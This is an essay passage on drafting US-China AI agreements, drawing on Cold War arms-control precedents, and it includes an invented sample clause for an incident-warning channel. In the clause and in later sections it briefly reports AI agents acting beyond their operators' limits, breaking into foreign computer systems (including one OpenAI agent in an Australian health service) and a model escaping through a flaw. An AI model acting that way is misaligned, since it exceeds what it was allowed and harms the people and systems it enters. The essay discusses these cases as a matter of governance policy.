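Another method is to put the principles in the main text and the working rules in an annex. In September 1971 the United States, Britain, France and the Soviet Union signed an agreement on Berlin without agreeing whether it applied to the whole city, as the Western governments thought, or only to the western part, as Moscow thought. The four governments called the territory "the relevant area" and declared that the practical arrangements would not affect anyone's legal position. The annexes were much more exact. For example, border officials would normally check only the seals and papers of a sealed lorry crossing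 East Germany to West Berlin. The agreement lasted until Germany reunited in 1990.

Some disputes over the main text still affected the annexes. The Soviet Union accepted in the main text that "ties" between West Berlin and West Germany would develop. There was no official German version, so West German translators chose *Bindungen*, meaning bonds, and the East Germans chose *Verbindungen*, which can mean mere connections. When West Germany set up a federal environment agency in West Berlin in 1974, East Germany called this a breach and barred the agency's staff from the transit routes. An AI agreement should therefore specify that warnings continue during a dispute over principles.

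Mismatched translations have done far more damage elsewhere. The Amharic text of an 1889 treaty allowed Ethiopia's emperor to use Italy's help in dealing with other powers, while the Italian text required him to. Italy claimed a protectorate based on its version, and the two countries went to war.

Governments can prevent such disputes by agreeing that one language prevails. Britain's 1858 treaty with China gave precedence to the English text, but China signed it under military pressure and is unlikely to want to repeat the precedent. The better course is to make both texts authentic, have each side's linguists check them before the announcement, and attach a list of terms. China has done similar work before, leading a group of the five recognized nuclear powers that published a glossary of more than 200 nuclear terms in Chinese, English, French and Russian in 2015.

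A glossary can settle how a term is translated without settling the policy, so the parties also need to test the important terms on cases. In *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a prize essay in China Focus, the student Charlie Andrade proposes that AI safety bodies from the two countries jointly define "iteration", "help" and "autonomous" for any ban on dangerous AI.

### Statements with an answer attached

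SALT I shows that labelling a statement as unilateral is not enough to stop people from treating it as agreed. The negotiators kept agreed statements separate from unilateral ones, but American politicians still treated the US definition of a heavy missile as a Soviet promise. A better record would also include the other side's reply, whether it accepts the statement, rejects it, or only promises not to contradict it.

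Carter and Brezhnev came close to this in June 1979. The Soviets would not let SALT II limit their Backfire bomber, which they said could not reach the United States on a normal mission. Brezhnev instead gave Carter a written statement that the Soviet Union would not raise the bomber's production rate, and confirmed that this meant no more than 30 aircraft a year. Carter replied that he considered the promise essential to the treaty. Each government therefore knew what the other had said and how important the promise was. The Senate never approved SALT II, so the arrangement was never fully tested.

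If the two sides had kept such a record in Shenzhen, Chinese officials would have had to respond to Bessent's claim that the two leaders agreed to keep humans in military decisions, perhaps by writing "accepted" or "not discussed" beside it. Even if they had left the space blank, American officials would have had a warning not to announce an agreement.

### Dates that force a decision

A promise to review a text is weak if nothing happens when the review fails. Members of the World Trade Organization began their promised review of the rules on plant patents in 1999 and have never resolved the question.

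An expiry date puts more pressure on both sides. Carter and Deng signed a science and technology agreement in January 1979, and the two countries usually renewed it every five years. By 2023 many American politicians thought it helped China more than the United States. Washington and Beijing extended it twice, by six months each time, let it lapse in August 2024, and signed a narrower version that December. The new version covers only basic research and has stronger provisions on sharing data and settling disputes. The deadline gave American critics a chance to demand changes without canceling the agreement.

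Expiry dates also give opponents a regular chance to end an agreement, perhaps over an unrelated dispute. They suit a warning channel better than a promise about nuclear weapons, which should not lapse because two delegations failed to meet.

### A commission for ambiguous situations

The parties need a forum for disputes that cannot wait until a review. In Article XIII of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to set up a Standing Consultative Commission to deal with compliance and "related situations which may be considered ambiguous". They created it in December 1972. Each side appointed a commissioner with a small staff, and the commission met in Geneva at least twice a year. Its proceedings were secret unless both commissioners agreed to publish them.

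The commission worked fairly well during the 1970s. The Soviets, for example, admitted their delay in dismantling old launchers. In 1975 the Americans complained that a Soviet air defence radar had been tracking missiles during tests. The treaty prohibited testing air defences "in an ABM mode", but the negotiators had not fully defined the phrase. The radar activity stopped within weeks, and in 1978 the commissioners agreed on a more detailed definition. The United States got the result it wanted without the Soviets having to admit wrongdoing in public.

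The US-Soviet Standing Consultative Commission failed to resolve the dispute over the Krasnoyarsk radar because its two commissioners took instructions from their governments and nobody could outvote them or issue a ruling. By 1985, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger was calling the commission an Orwellian "memory hole" into which American complaints disappeared.

Secrecy helped at first because it let officials concede small points, but it also let critics suspect that the State Department was hiding violations. A commission on AI could keep its discussions private but publish a yearly list of the questions raised and settled. It would be useful when both sides want to keep the agreement and have found a gap in it, but of little use against a government that was cheating.

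### Two agreements about ships

American and Soviet warships often shadowed each other dangerously in the 1960s. In May 1967 an American destroyer collided with Soviet ships twice in two days in the Sea of Japan. Five years later, in the same week as SALT I, the two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement. Under it, captains and pilots must not aim guns or missiles at the other side's ships in mock attacks or shine searchlights on a ship's bridge, and they must signal their intentions when close together. Each government warns mariners three to five days before dangerous exercises and sends complaints through naval attachés, and the navies review the record every year.

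The negotiators failed to agree on a minimum distance between ships, so a ship watching another need only stay far enough away to avoid the risk of collision. That standard is vague, but captains in both navies already followed the same international rules of navigation and could usually tell when a ship was too close. AI developers do not yet have a comparable shared practice, so their governments would have to spell out more.

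The agreement also left open when warships could pass through another country's territorial waters. In February 1988, two Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American ones in the Black Sea in a dispute over this question, and the following year the two governments signed a common interpretation of the law. Dangerous encounters had become less common after 1972. Better relations in the early 1970s were probably part of the reason, but the yearly reviews continued after relations worsened.

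The US-China maritime consultation agreement of January 1998 set up yearly meetings between the two countries' officers without such rules, and allowed them to form working groups on safety at sea. On April 1, 2001, an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided off Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and China held the 24 American crew members for 11 days. Each government blamed the other's pilot, and they disagreed about whether American planes should be spying there. They held a special meeting under the agreement in September, five months after the crew had gone home.

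The two countries added rules for encounters at sea in 2014 and in the air in 2015, but the Pentagon still counted more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft in the two years to autumn 2023. Exact rules can prevent misunderstandings, but they do much less to stop a government from taking risks on purpose to drive the other side away.

Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, take the 1998 maritime agreement as a model. They argue that Washington and Beijing can sustain such talks if meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides see some value in attending. This is a generous reading, since China cancelled the maritime talks in August 2022 over Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan and did not resume them until April 2024. But they would also add features that the 1998 agreement lacked, including shared definitions, procedures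 for reporting an incident and a joint review afterwards. The reporting procedures matter most, because an officer handling an incident needs to know whom to call before the next annual meeting.

### A sample clause for the incident channel

The following clause is an invented example of how these devices might fit together. Neither government has proposed it. Bold marks the exact phrases and italics mark the open ones.

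1. The two sides hold *different views on how the world should govern AI and on export controls*. Nothing in this clause changes those views.
2. Each side will warn the other when an AI system **run by a private operator in its territory** has **acted outside the operator's limits** and has **entered or damaged a computer system in the other's territory without permission**.
3. The first warning is due **within 72 hours of the operator's discovery**. It will give **the time, the kind of system affected and whether any government ordered the action**. It need not explain *the cause*, and it does not admit *responsibility*.
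4. Either side may ask about a suspected incident. The other will answer **within 24 hours**, even if only to say that it does not yet know.
5. "AI" in the English text and *rengong zhineng* in the Chinese text mean **the same technology, which the United States also calls super intelligence**. Both texts are authentic.
6. **The offices named in the annex** will meet every six months to settle questions about this clause. It expires **after two years** unless both sides renew it.

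| Phrase | Open or exact | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Views on governance and export controls | Open | Nobody needs to settle them in order to send a warning |
| Private operator in its territory | Exact | Each government must know which cases are its own; neither would report its spies |
| Outside the operator's limits | Exact | Leaves out a hacker whose AI does what he wants |
| Entered or damaged a system in the other's territory | Exact | Leaves out odd behaviour in a laboratory |
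| 72 hours and 24 hours | Exact | Both sides must be able to tell when a message is late |
| Contents of the first warning | Exact | The recipient has to judge whether it is under attack |
| Cause and responsibility | Open | Investigations take weeks, and fear of blame would delay the call |
| The two names for AI | Exact | Each side keeps its own word, but neither can use it to narrow the duty |
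| The offices | Exact | An official must know whom to call |
| Two years | Exact | Forces a decision if the clause works badly |

The phrase about the operator's limits is less exact than it looks, because a careless company may never have set any. The six-monthly meeting would have to deal with such cases.

The clause leaves out some serious dangers, such as criminals using a model to attack banks, which worried Bessent in May. 虎嗅网's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese business site, describes another from the spring of 2026. An American military analyst used a chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East, and the resulting report wrongly stated that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and special forces had assembled to board the ship before a senior analyst caught the mistake.

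No AI system had broken into a Chinese computer, so the sample clause would not have required a warning. Washington would also have been reluctant to tell Beijing that it had nearly boarded a Chinese ship. The separate arrangement on military crisis communications should cover this kind of error, with its own trigger, such as an armed approach to the other country's vessel. A single clause broad enough to cover both cases would probably be too vague for either.

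### How much should they sign?

The R Street Institute cites two precedents for its advice to sign nothing. The first is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, in which five powers limited their battleships. In the institute's account, Japan pulled out in 1934 and built without limit, while the others had navies planned around the treaty. The second is the Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviet Union violated while remaining a party. The convention is the better warning, because Japan's rivals had time to respond. In December 1934 Japan gave the two years' notice that the naval treaty required, and the limits applied to it until the end of 1936.

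Both precedents concern limits on weapons. The R Street Institute does not object to crisis channels or voluntary norms, because they would not slow American developers. It could probably accept the sample clause as a non-binding arrangement, but it fears that talks will drift, particularly if finance officials want a document to show at a summit.

In a Brookings commentary, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) also oppose negotiating mutual limits. They want technical experts to meet regularly and compare ways of testing models and reducing a short list of risks. Neither side would adopt a safeguard in exchange for the other doing the same. They criticize Chris McGuire, a former Biden official, for wanting an agreement that would constrain China's AI development and, modestly, America's. They also think the industry analyst Paul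 Triolo expects too much when he proposes red lines for cyber operations and military escalation. They think such limits might come later, once the two sides have some trust.

MacCarthy and Schonander take the Lima sentence on nuclear weapons as their model. They argue that each government already wanted to keep humans in control, so the two governments had to negotiate only the timing and setting of the announcement. They underrate the drafting, which took about a year and produced nearly identical wording. The sentence is also a poor model for a warning, which is useless unless both sides apply the same trigger. MacCarthy and Schonander do allow for a promise between the governments to get in touch about urgent developments.

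The Trump administration's plans were close to theirs shortly before Shenzhen. Bessent expected the two countries to use the dialogue to share testing methods and create a direct channel for alerts (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Lonergan's *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) classes such steps as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary acts that make rivals more transparent to each other without limiting what they build. James Lewis, who has negotiated with China, said at a Brookings event in October that arms control was not a suitable framework for AI at this stage because the two countries see the risks differently and lack the necessary data (China Daily, *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue*, 2026).

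Other proposals go further. In *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the Center for American Progress urged the two governments to discuss the speed of advanced AI development. Andrade wants outside auditors to check training runs above a compute threshold, and argues that this is practical because only about two dozen organizations in the two countries work on frontier AI.

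People who favour limits have a good reply to Brookings. If each government fears that slowing down will hand the lead to the other, comparing test methods will not reassure either. But Andrade's short list of laboratories does not resolve R Street's objection, because auditors would visit only the laboratories they knew about, and a cheat would train its model elsewhere. Both arguments therefore depend on how soon inspectors could find a hidden training run, because until they can, a binding limit would mostly restrain the government that meant to keep it.

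Chinese scholars tend to favour shared principles, crisis channels and safety baselines, but they do not want to accept American export controls in exchange. The Fudan University researchers write that China is willing to discuss AI safety but unlikely to accept "conditional approval" of chip sales in place of fair access to the market. They also call chips the most readily verifiable test of both sides' sincerity in the AI talks, which links the talks to export controls even if nobody offers to exchange one for the other. Washington's advice to keep the subjects apart can look to a reader in Beijing like a request to cooperate while the United States holds China back.

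MacCarthy and Schonander argue that safety talks should not be used to weaken Chinese AI. They would leave export controls to other talks and would not press China to restrict its open-source models. McGuire, who wants tighter export controls, agrees that the safety talks should not cover them.

Events in 2026 give this separation some support. On September 8, American agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying the abilities of American models, yet China attended the AI talks less than two weeks later, according to 虎嗅网. In November, Washington tightened its chip restrictions, including on rented computing power in overseas data centres, three days before Xi met Trump. China went ahead with both the talks and the meeting, although in 2024 it had suspended nuclear talks over arms sales to Taiwan. Officials cannot count on China going ahead every time, so the sample clause states the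 disagreement over exports in its first line.

A warning channel is the only measure that fits all these positions. It does not restrict American research or require inspectors, and China can join without accepting export controls. People who want limits can treat it as a first test of whether the two governments keep a precisely worded promise.

### Congress, allies and companies

Agreement between the two governments would not be enough to prevent charges of bad faith, as Congress showed in 1979 with the Taiwan Relations Act. Since August 1972, American law has required the State Department to send Congress the texts of international agreements that do not go to the Senate as treaties, and Congress has extended the rule to important non-binding documents. A non-binding understanding that exists only in conversation, such as the one Bessent described after Shenzhen, is easier to keep from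 legislators. Legislators should see the unilateral statements and the replies along with the main text, because those show where the governments differ.

Allies also have a stake in the agreement because AI incidents cross borders. Suppose an American company's AI agent breaks into computers in Shanghai and Sydney on the same day. Under the sample clause, the United States must warn China within 72 hours but does not have to warn Australia. Australia would be justifiably angry to learn that China had heard first. The United States could avoid this by promising its allies equally fast warnings and telling China that it has done so.

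Companies hold most of the evidence and can be slow to share it. OpenAI's agent entered the Australian health service in June, but OpenAI did not notice until August and did not notify the government until September 10, according to 央视新闻's *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026), a Chinese television report. That was at least ten days after OpenAI found the problem. Under the sample clause, the same delay after a break-in in China would have put the American government in breach before it knew anything had happened. Each country would therefore need a domestic rule requiring companies to report within perhaps 24 hours, and should have it in place before making the promise.

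Some details have to stay secret, such as the flaw that let a model escape. Secret promises can also work when they require a single act. In October 1962 Robert Kennedy privately told the Soviet ambassador that American missiles would leave Turkey within a few months. They were gone by the following April, which left little to dispute. A secret promise that creates a continuing duty is harder to sustain, because new officials inherit it and may not know what their predecessors meant. Nixon's private assurances on Taiwan and Reagan's unpublished reading of the 1982 communiqué both had this weakness. A confidential annex should therefore add detail to the public text without creating exceptions to it.

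The AI channel may already have private rules. The Chinese television report quotes Kevin Rudd, who heads the Asia Society, as saying he understood that the channel had begun to operate. If Rudd is right, officials in both capitals are following instructions the public has not seen. Legislators, allies and companies may not learn what those instructions require until after the first missed warning.
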